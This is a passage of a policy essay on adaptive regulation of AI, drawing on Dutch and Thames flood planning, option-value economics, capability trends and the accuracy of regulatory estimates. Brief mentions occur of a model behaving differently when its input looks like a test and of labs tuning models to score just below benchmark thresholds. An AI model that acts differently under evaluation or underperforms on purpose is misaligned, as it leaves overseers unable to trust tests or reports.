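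They considered it illogical to start with the biggest works, which might prove unnecessary and which the government could build later. The government would only have to keep that option open, through measures such as controlling what people build near the lake. Some early choices would rule it out. For example, if the Dutch responded to rising seas by installing huge pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, they could no longer store more water by raising it.

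The map also helped with disagreements about values. People who trust government control, people who put the environment first and people who prefer markets would choose different routes, but they could all begin by using water more efficiently and put off their remaining disagreements for decades.

The sell-by dates depend heavily on the target. Later model runs suggested that the existing policy would last about 50 years instead of 30 if the Dutch accepted a water shortage once every ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep targets vague, and then nobody can tell when an action has expired.

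They also admit that triggers can be hard to detect. River floods vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate might go undetected for a long time, while sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to track. The IJsselmeer study was a simplified exercise that relied on expert judgement. They also quote an earlier warning that watching one plan proves little without "a competing parallel plan", a problem that Van Riper's war game shared.

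### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used this kind of planning for over a decade. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its first adaptive plan for the estuary in 2012. The agency monitors change every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

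The plan's central idea is to fix the heights of future defences but let the dates for building them change. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years, lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. The agency's limit on closures of the Thames Barrier works much like a trigger. It wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because each closure blocks ships and leaves less time for maintenance. By the time rising tides are forecast to break that limit, the walls upstream must be higher so that the barrier can stay open more often. Because the limit is an average, the 50 closures in the stormy winter of 2013–14 did not by themselves trigger any action.

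The review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. It also found 14% more people and 17% more homes in the area than in 2009. The defences may have encouraged some of that growth, since people are more willing to build where they feel safe.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the upstream walls are now due by 2050 instead of 2065, and that the government must choose a replacement for the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050. Under a fixed plan from 2012, the walls would have come 15 years too late. The agency had favoured upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but it kept all the options open after finding that their costs and benefits had become much closer.

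In August 2026, however, the Financial Times reported that the barrier was wearing out faster than expected. It opened in 1984, and its builders expected it to last until 2030, though the agency later extended that estimate to 2070 (Greenwich Wire, 2026). Senior officials now think it may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because they have had to close the gates more often than planned. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that a new barrier could cost at least £20 billion, up from earlier estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and take up to 30 years to build.

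If construction takes 30 years, a barrier needed in 2050 required a decision in 2020, and one needed in 2060 requires a decision in 2030. The plan's deadline is 2040. Closures are also expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, but the walls that would reduce them are not due until 2050, and some officials doubt that landowners will cooperate in time. A trigger helps only if the warning comes early enough to notice it, decide and build before the harm arrives. On the Thames, the agency has good measurements, a slow-moving threat and nobody trying to deceive it, yet it may no longer have enough time.

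The reviews also run a little late. The Environment Agency planned to publish the first update in 2022 but published it in April 2023. The next monitoring review was due in 2025, and the agency added a summary to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) documents in August 2026. A delay of about a year hardly matters for a flood plan that runs to 2100, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

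### If-then commitments and conditional laws

AI companies already use a version of signposts and triggers. In an if-then commitment, a lab pledges to have a certain safeguard in place if a model turns out to have a certain capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such pledges. Under a typical one, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the lab must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help.

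These pledges have an advantage over the Thames plan because their trigger is a capability rather than a harm, so a lab can test for it before anyone gets hurt. But the lab judges its own results, and the test has to detect the capability. As Kaplan admitted about Fable 5.2, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany considers the pledges insufficient because they do not bind every lab, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide how much safety is enough. Skladany wants legislators to pass laws now that impose duties only when stated conditions are met. Some would use triggers, such as a ban on training models on known weaknesses in human judgement once the models reach a set benchmark score. Others would use sliding scales, such as limits on who may use medical research models that tighten as the models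 become more powerful.

A third group would branch like a decision tree. If AI led to mounting job losses, the law would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If it led to job growth, the law would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Lawmakers would not have to guess which would happen, so they would have one less excuse to wait.

The employment trigger is easy to measure, but unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions. The benefits could start whatever the cause, which may be sensible. Otherwise, officials would have to work out how many jobs AI destroyed, and the trigger would no longer be automatic. A benchmark score avoids that problem, but a lab could train its models to score just below the threshold, much as Kaplan expects labs to make their loss look worse.

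Skladany also argues that conditional laws would give labs stability, because they would know in advance how the law would respond to each development. But labs would then also know which results to avoid showing. Skladany reassures legislators that they could amend the law later, but that option makes the law less stable for labs. Governments could limit gaming and keep some stability by publishing the duties and varying the tests, so that a lab knows what will happen if its model is dangerous but cannot prepare for the particular questions.

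*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published by George Washington University in September 2026, makes the broadest recent proposal. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, on the grounds that regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. Regulators would periodically review and update their rules. For extreme risks, the paper adds scenario planning, so that officials think through possible disasters in advance.

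Its most useful idea for cascading effects is reactive risks, which arise when companies or users respond to a rule by evading or opposing it. The paper recommends that regulators try to prevent such reactions and also prepare to cope with them. For a perplexity limit, this could mean also tracking finished models, as Kaplan recommends, while funding better ways to monitor heavily trained models in case labs turn to reinforcement learning anyway.

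### Who writes the list

The main objection to all these methods is that someone still has to foresee which futures and triggers to include. Suppose the invented regret table had a fourth column, in which AI is harmful but the labs' reports look fine, so the trigger never fires. The licence would cost 20, as in the other harmful future. Having no rule would cost 100, and the triggered rule would cost 105, because the country would suffer the full harm and also pay for the reporting. The triggered rule's largest regret would rise from 25 to 85, the highest of the three policies, and the licence would become the best choice. The earlier figures are unchanged, so the result depends on which futures the analyst included.

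One reply is that listing a possibility is much easier than predicting it. A planner doesn't need to know how likely the case in the fourth column is, only that it could happen, and a computer can combine thousands of possibilities that no committee would have time to discuss. Lempert, Popper and Bankes hoped that with enough scenarios, one would come close to whatever actually happened. This works well for unexpected combinations, like the three conditions that together broke the water plan. But a computer combines only the factors that someone has put in. A model that varied only the cost of licences and the speed of progress could run a million times without producing a scenario in which a lab's reports were misleading.

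A better approach is to tie the trigger to the result instead of the cause. The water agency's trigger was the gap between supply and demand, so a drought, a burst of house-building or something nobody had thought of would have set it off. Barrier closures on the Thames work the same way, since officials can count them without knowing why storms have become worse. Regular reviews are another safeguard, because officials have to look at the whole plan even when no trigger has fired.

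This is the strongest case for adaptive policy, and it greatly reduces how much anyone has to foresee. But it only works if the result is visible early enough to act on. A regulator might notice within months that AI-assisted fraud was growing and tighten a rule in time to prevent most of it. If the first visible result is an engineered pandemic, an outcome trigger will fire after the damage has become permanent.

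Labs also differ from rivers in that they respond to the trigger. A planner can treat next year's rainfall as a range of possibilities, but a lab will read the rule and then choose the response that suits it best, so averaging over its possible responses would be a mistake. It makes more sense to ask how a company would beat each trigger if it tried, roughly as Van Riper did with the American fleet, and to add the answer to the list of futures.

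## Acting early when mistakes may be permanent

If the harm would be permanent by the time a trigger fired, a government has to decide before it has the evidence. People who agree that nobody can forecast AI well still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to wait until they know more, while others want them to restrict AI now, or to pass temporary rules and withdraw them if the danger turns out to be small. They disagree mostly about which mistakes a government can correct later.

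### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should not need approval before they build something new. In the R Street Institute's interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he argues that governments that plan around hypothetical worst cases also prevent good outcomes. His main example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution has regulated out of existence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject his hands-off approach to AI but accept much of this history. They think the barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. If so, those deaths were a cascading effect of safety rules, because utilities that did not build reactors kept burning fossil fuels.

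Early rules also tend to miss their targets. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has held up much better. They chose both cases, so the comparison proves little, but there is already a similar case in AI. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

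Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that good policy comes from experience, and that rushing to regulate tools such as AI companions cuts that experience short. People who expect AI to become powerful can also favor waiting. The policy writer Dean Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years, but he still wanted to let the problem take shape first, because early rules could lock in bad outcomes.

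Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, urged a committee of the US House of Representatives to turn this idea into law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, his learning period would block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and override confusing state and local rules. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

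The moratorium would have hampered some of the learning it was meant to allow. Governments would have learned more about AI but less about how AI companies react to rules, because the states could not have tried any. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser object more broadly that not acting is itself a decision, much like letting pollution spread before starting to clean it up. But one of their examples supports Thierer. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which were exploding.

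### The case for precaution

Thierer makes an exception for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Advocates of precaution can accept the last two conditions and ask why he needs the others. Suppose a licensing law costs 60 if AI is benign and prevents a harm of size $H$ if AI is dangerous. The law is worth having on average when the chance of danger is above

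$$\frac{60}{60+H}$$

For a harm of 100, that chance is about 38%. For a harm of 1,000 it is under 6%, and for a harm of 10,000 it is 0.6%. So the worse the possible outcome, the less confident a government needs to be in its forecast before acting. A country that delays a safe technology loses some years of its benefits but can still adopt it later, whereas it may have no chance to try again if it loses control of a dangerous one.

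How much precaution is required depends on the version of the precautionary principle. The strictest forbids anything that might be dangerous until its maker proves it safe, which Winter and Bullock argue would forbid every revolutionary technology. The European Union's milder version weighs the harm of regulating against the harm of failing to. Some scholars treat human extinction as infinitely bad, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or pandemic that could cause extinction, so the same reasoning would forbid requiring a licence for it.

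Winter and Bullock make the more practical objection that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue theirs. Suppose a licence lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by domestic AI by three percentage points, but raises the chance of one caused by foreign AI by four, because less careful developers take the lead. The licence then does harm, and the larger the catastrophe, the greater the harm. So an advocate of precaution doesn't need to know how likely the disaster is, but does need to know whether the rule makes it more or less likely overall. That requires forecasting the direction of a cascading effect, which Kaplan and Pachocki could not agree on for a limit on perplexity.

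### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made an argument that partly supports both camps. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that society can still change the course of a young technology, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the harms are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing its form, and its effects appear only once people use it widely. Control becomes harder later because other technologies and institutions develop around the first one, so changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

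Collingridge advised people to choose decisions they could easily correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He judged how easy a decision was to correct by its control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once the decision turns out to be mistaken. When nobody knows that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them loses less. A good choice is also insensitive to error, meaning people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up nearly as well off as if they had chosen correctly.

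He tested this on high-rise buildings assembled from standard parts, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. They had long lead times, came in large units, needed heavy capital spending and depended on special infrastructure. These features can make a technology cheap to run, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to reverse. The largest AI data centres share at least the last three.

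Collingridge argued that forecasts can help make themselves true. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build plenty of power stations, because a shortage seems worse than a surplus. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the planners appear to have been right. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The forecast came true partly because people acted on it, so its accuracy is poor evidence that the planners understood the system. A government that subsidised data centres because it expected heavy use of AI could easily create the same effect.

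Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence a decision against more powerful interests. The small, flexible systems he recommends also give up economies of scale. And his advice offers little guidance where every option rules out some later choices, as when a country must either accept a dangerous technology or let a rival have it first.

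Rules, like technologies, become harder to change once they are established, and Collingridge's admirers on both sides of the AI debate have to account for this. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments can change a rule once they know better, but concede that institutions prefer stability to revision. Thierer suspects that AI companies want regulation in order to keep competitors out. If he is right, companies that already held a licence would be the first to oppose repealing the licensing requirement.

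### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists had worked out the value of flexibility six years before Collingridge's book. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. In the same year Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could spare the forests and still build the road later, but it could not get the forests back after building the road. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

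Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the narrower term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

In an invented example, AI has a 40% chance of proving dangerous. A permanent licence saves 100 if AI is dangerous and costs 60 if it is not, for an expected gain of 4. If the government instead waits a year to find out, and licenses only if AI is dangerous, it loses 20 of the 100 and the expected gain is 32. If it licenses now and repeals the licence after a year if AI proves benign, the licence costs only 10 in that case and the expected gain is 34.

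| Choice | AI is dangerous (40%) | AI is benign (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent licence now | 100 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 80 | 0 | 32 |
| Licence now, repeal if benign | 100 | −10 | 34 |
| The same, but repeal fails half the time | 100 | −35 | 19 |

A government that saw the choice as now or never would make the error Henry described and adopt the permanent licence, because it is worth 4, which is more than nothing. Waiting is worth eight times as much, because it avoids the loss of 60 if AI is benign and gives up only a fifth of the savings if it is not.

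Waiting is better here only because the government learns something in the meantime. If it learned nothing, it could still impose the licence a year late, which would save 80 or cost 50 and be worth 2 on average. Learning raises that average to 32, so the quasi-option value is 30. Investment economists usually use a slightly different measure, which Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Their option value is the net gain from postponing, which here is 32 minus 4, or 28.

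The repealable licence does slightly better than waiting because it also protects people during the first year. But its advantage is small and depends on repeal. Let $p$ be the chance of danger, $L$ the loss from waiting, $c$ the cost of one year of an unnecessary licence, $C$ the cost of a permanent one, and $f$ the chance that repeal fails. Licensing now beats waiting when

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,\big[\,c + f\,(C-c)\,\big]$$

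With the numbers above, the condition becomes $8 > 6 + 30f$, so the licence is the better choice only if repeal fails less than about 7% of the time. Believing a politician's promise that a rule is temporary therefore takes a great deal of trust that a later legislature will repeal it.

Unlike the regret table, this calculation needs a probability of danger, and people who disagree about AI will choose different ones. If repeal always works, the temporary licence is better than waiting for anyone who thinks the chance of danger is above one in three. If repeal fails half the time, the licence is better only for those who think the chance is above about 64%.

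Temporary rules can also discourage investment. Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending by firms is also irreversible and can usually be postponed. A company that doesn't know whether a licence will exist next year therefore has a reason to wait. If that hesitation raised the cost of the temporary year from 10 to more than about 13, regulators would do better to wait than to introduce the licence, even if repeal never failed. But firms may also hold back while regulators wait, if they expect a licence next year.

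The theory's original proofs also cover only all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. Later economists found that flexibility is not always better when a planner can choose how much to commit. AI rules can be light or heavy, so keeping options open is a good presumption but not provably best in every case.

### When a company does the permanent thing

Advocates of permissionless innovation can cite option value as a reason not to impose a licence prematurely, but it is also a reason against some acts of the companies they defend. A company that offers a model through its own servers can change or withdraw it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, which is equivalent to repeal always failing in the example.

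Suppose there is again a 40% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing its weights causes 100 units of harm if it is dangerous and 80 units of benefit if it is not. The expected value of publishing today is 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100, or 8. Testing the model for a year first reduces the benefit from 80 to 70. If the test reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the weights are published only if it is not, the expected value is 0.6 × 70, or 42. Delay is much better here because the permanent act is now the company's.

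The company may not see it that way, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If it expects to bear less than 15 of the 100, it does better by publishing at once. The law may not prevent this. Winter and Bullock discuss Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They think a company could probably have legally released an equally capable model to the public without warning.

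A government could require a year of testing before anyone publishes the weights of such a model. This rule might also outlast its purpose and become a permanent ban, which would be worth nothing in the example because it prevents both the harm and the benefits. Even so, the rule would be better than immediate publication unless it had more than about an 81% chance of becoming a ban. The licence could tolerate only a 7% failure rate because the alternative was a year of waiting that would do little harm, whereas the alternative here is publication, which cannot be undone. The case for the rule would be much weaker if a foreign lab had already published equally capable weights, since the delay would then prevent little harm.

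### What a year of learning is worth now

The example assumed that a year's delay loses only a fifth of the possible savings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give a reason to doubt that. Their measure, for the evaluator METR, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On their largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year:

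$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Another year at the same pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If a regulator spent that year studying today's models, companies would have replaced them by the time the study was done. The ten-year moratorium that the House approved would have lasted for 33 doublings at that pace, far too many to extrapolate sensibly.

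The growth rate looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's chart to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in a 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons were less reliable, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

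The trend may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, one extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure has also grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. Naam explains the gap by noting that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, while real jobs are messy. This is a strong reason to expect AI to transform offices later than the charts suggest. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a system has worked.

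If capability does grow tenfold in a year, the loss from waiting could easily be 50 instead of 20. Waiting would then be worth 20, and the repealable licence would beat it as long as repeal failed less than about 47% of the time, up from 7% when the loss was 20. The permanent licence would beat waiting only if waiting lost more than 90 of the 100. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for temporary rules more than the case for permanent ones, and it makes an imperfect repeal procedure much easier to accept.

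Waiting a year is also worth less if the government learns less from it. The example assumed that the government would know by the end of the year whether AI is dangerous. Suppose instead that tests give the right answer with probability $q$, whether or not AI is dangerous. Waiting is then worth $62q - 30$, or about 26 if the tests are right 90% of the time and about 20 if they are right 80% of the time. If they are right less than roughly 55% of the time, the government would do better to adopt the permanent licence at once.

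Outsiders already have trouble learning how fast AI capabilities are advancing. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central one as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, so even evaluators with unusual access were left with a wide range of estimates.

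Winter and Bullock's own proposal, radical optionality, is meant to address this weakness. They would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to learn and respond, through reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protections and tests of new models. In the example, every ten points of accuracy that these measures added to the tests would raise the value of waiting by about 6. The burden on companies would be small. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

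This still requires someone to start early. Winter and Bullock stress that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, and that institutions react badly to exponential growth. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year. At the present rate, AI time horizons would double between six and seven times in the two years it might take to build a competent regulator.

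## Is regulation more predictable than war?

Mattis rejected effects-based planning mainly because an enemy has free will. Companies have free will too, and the leading AI labs employ very clever people. But some differences between a company that dislikes a rule and an army under attack make the company's reactions easier to foresee.

### A commander and a regulator

War and regulation differ most in what the other side wants. An enemy gains when a war plan fails, so it will accept heavy losses to defeat the plan. A company mostly wants to make money, and some companies gain from a rule. When governments began to phase out CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, the chemical company du Pont held patents on promising substitutes. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) suggests that du Pont may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win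 market share. AI labs often resist particular rules, but none would profit from the catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent.

A regulator can also find out more, because it can demand records and ask companies what they would do. But companies know why it is asking and may exaggerate the cost of complying. Before the US acid rain programme began, industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. AI companies may not know the answers themselves. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues argue in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that nobody has a reliable forecast of even many near-term risks, partly because AI systems tend to gain abilities unexpectedly.

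Regulators' clearest advantage is that they can compel companies to act, but only within their own borders and only in ways the companies can manage. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told lead smelters to clean their air with engineering controls. The controls proved infeasible, and more than ten years later OSHA still could not enforce its limits that way. Companies relied mostly on protective gear instead, which shielded workers but left lead in the air.

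Commanders usually get better feedback. Deptula had daily reports, while a regulator may wait years for data and even then cannot observe what would have happened without the rule. However, regulators can compare places that adopted a rule with places that did not, while commanders can rarely compare different approaches to the same war.

Regulators normally have more time to correct a mistake than military commanders do, but AI reduces that advantage. LaForge and colleagues report that the computation used to train AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. The European Union's data protection regulation took more than six years to go from proposal to application. At that rate of doubling, training computation would grow roughly 4,000-fold in six years.

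A regulator can probably predict the first reaction to a rule better than a commander can predict an enemy's, but will take longer to learn whether the prediction was right.

### The closed-system test on four AI rules

Mattis still accepted effects-based planning for closed systems. Whether an AI rule meets that condition depends on the steps between the rule and its aim, and on who can change their behaviour along the way.

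Incident reporting rules require labs to tell the government when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. For this to make AI safer, labs have to notice and report incidents, officials have to recognise which ones matter, and somebody has to fix the cause. The rules don't stop labs from doing anything profitable, so labs have little reason to reorganise their work around them. The first step is the most likely to fail because labs have a large say in whether an event counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that labs may underreport under the EU's AI Act, and illustrates the risk with a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

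A compute threshold works if the most dangerous models use the most computation, labs do not redesign their training to stay below the threshold, and the duties above it make models safer. Counting computation comes close to passing Mattis's test, since a chip performs a known number of operations a second. The rest depends on what people do. Labs can adapt, and smaller developers can stay below the threshold by training on the output of larger models.

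A chip export control depends on a longer chain of events. Exporters have to stop selling, the rival country has to fail to get the chips through smugglers or foreign data centres, and its own chipmakers have to fail to fill the gap. The shortage then has to slow the rival's AI, and the delay has to produce the security advantage that the government imposing the control wanted. Chipmakers, middlemen, allied governments, and the rival's government and companies can all adapt. Export controls are the policy instrument most like war because the rival government wants them to fail.

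A lab can pause its own training just by giving an order, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A pause meant to make the whole field safer requires labs everywhere to stop, governments to detect cheating, safety researchers to use the time well, and labs to apply their findings when training resumes. A lab that spent the pause buying chips could start training a much larger model as soon as it ended, which would undo part of the benefit.

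| Rule | Links | Chance that all hold, at 80% each | Groups that can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 51% | Labs |
| Compute threshold | 3 | 51% | Labs, smaller developers |
| Chip export control | 5 | 33% | Chipmakers, middlemen, allies, rival government, rival companies |
| Worldwide pause | 4 | 41% | Labs, governments, investors, researchers |

The percentages are only a rough guide. They are calculated as if the links were independent, and an analyst who split one link into two would get a lower figure for the same rule. The last column is more useful to a planner, especially if it includes someone who gains when the rule fails.

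None of the four rules passes the test as a whole, but part of each nearly does. Officials can count operations, check whether a shipment left a port, and tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it is running. For those parts, planning backwards from the intended effect should work about as well as it did against Iraq's power grid.

### Circumvention and backlash

The "reactive" risks described in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* include circumvention and backlash.

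Circumvention is fairly predictable when money is the motive. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $K$, evading it costs $e$, the chance of being caught is $p$ and the fine is $F$. A company that cares only about money will evade when

$$K > e + pF$$

If compliance costs a company $10 million, evasion costs $2 million and the fine is $30 million, the company evades when its chance of getting caught is 20%, because evasion then costs $8 million on average. At 30%, evasion costs $11 million on average, and the company complies. A regulator who roughly knows these figures can predict the choice without knowing anything about the chief executive. Mattis could not have used a similar calculation to predict what an enemy fighting for survival would do.

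In the formula, $p$ is zero if the way around a rule is legal, so a larger fine changes nothing. Kaplan expects labs to respond to a limit on perplexity by moving effort into reinforcement learning, which would not break the limit. A regulator who wants to foresee circumvention should therefore look for the cheapest legal alternative. Harrington and his colleagues describe how some farm pesticide rules led people to switch to compounds that persist for less time in the environment but are more acutely poisonous.

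Backlash is harder to put into a formula. On 14 November 2000, OSHA issued a rule to prevent injuries from strain and repetitive work. Congress overturned it, using for the first time a law that lets legislators cancel new regulations, and the president signed the repeal in March 2001. The White House's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* lists the rule as adding $4.8 billion in annual costs in 2000 and the repeal as removing them in 2001. However good OSHA's estimates were, they were for a rule that Congress soon repealed.

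### The record of official estimates

Researchers have compared some US impact assessments with what happened later, which gives an idea of how well regulators foresee at least the direct results of a rule.

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared advance estimates with later studies for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. An earlier version of the paper counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error. Of the 28 estimates of total cost, 14 were too high and three were too low.

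Estimates by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and when they were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. According to Harrington and colleagues, total costs came out lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected. For example, the steel industry spent far less on OSHA's coke-oven standard than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

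The White House's budget office, which reviews agencies' rules, then assembled a larger set of 47 rules that five agencies had issued between 1975 and 1996. The rules covered workplace hazards, cars, pesticides and air pollution, household appliances, and nuclear plants. The office also used the 25% standard, and it compared benefits as well as costs.

| Advance estimate | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
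|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 (38%) | 19 (40%) | 2 (4%) | 8 (17%) |
| Costs | 12 (26%) | 16 (34%) | 12 (26%) | 7 (15%) |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 (23%) | 22 (47%) | 14 (30%) | 0 |

The agencies predicted benefits less accurately than the totals suggest. Twelve of the 18 accurate estimates were for pesticide bans, and these were right by definition because the benefit was the amount of pesticide no longer used. For the other 26 rules with a checked benefit, 18 estimates were too high, six were accurate and two were too low. Later studies of three OSHA rules, on logging, scaffolds and electric power work, found no benefits. The cost estimates were much less biased, with 16 too high and 12 too low. All of that difference comes from energy standards for appliances, whose prices fell more than the Department of Energy had predicted.

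The White House thought agencies might be producing figures that favoured their own rules. Its decision to leave out nine cases from the earlier study also affected the result. It excluded them because no US federal agency had made the advance estimates, and seven of the nine rules had turned out to be better value than forecast. Both collections include only rules that somebody happened to study, so neither can show how accurate a typical estimate is.

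Later reviews had similar results. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, the research group Resources for the Future examined 22 environmental rules or requirements and found that regulators had overestimated the benefits by 25% or more in ten cases, got them about right in six and underestimated them in six. For costs, the most common error in nearly every survey is to overestimate.

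A decision can be right despite a very large error in the estimates, because judging whether benefits exceed costs takes far less accuracy than judging by how much. For the 1983 rule that required a third brake light on cars, regulators estimated the benefits at eight times their real level and the costs at half. The ratio of benefits to costs was therefore 16 times too high, but the light is still very good value.

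### Why costs come in below the estimate

Companies often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. When the EPA was estimating the cost of giving up CFCs in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making the coolant HFC-134a. From 1991 on, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. In the 1970s, officials expected a proposed limit on one chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After farmers changed their practices, only three animals had to be destroyed.

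These savings are also cascading effects, but welcome ones, and they seem to be larger when companies can choose their own method. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules in the 1999 paper that worked through prices or tradable permits. An AI regulator could therefore set a safety result that labs have to reach and let them compete to find the cheapest way to reach it, provided someone can measure the result.

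However, sulphur dioxide emissions would have fallen by about two million tons even without the rules, partly because the government had deregulated the railways, which made it cheaper to bring in low-sulphur coal.

The way agencies work also pushes cost estimates up. They often have to show that companies can meet a rule with existing technology, so they base their estimates on what that technology costs. They frequently soften a rule just before issuing it without updating the estimate. Companies complain when an estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high.

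### The side effects nobody measures

Almost all of this evidence concerns first-order effects. Harrington and his colleagues list which costs agencies usually count before issuing a rule. Agencies always include equipment and running costs, sometimes include lost jobs and closed plants, and never include discouraged investment, slower innovation or customers switching to other products. The White House's comparison also left out indirect costs. Economists who modelled the whole US economy put the long-run cost of regulation at 30% to 50% above direct spending, but nobody has tested such models against real outcomes, and doing so may not be possible.

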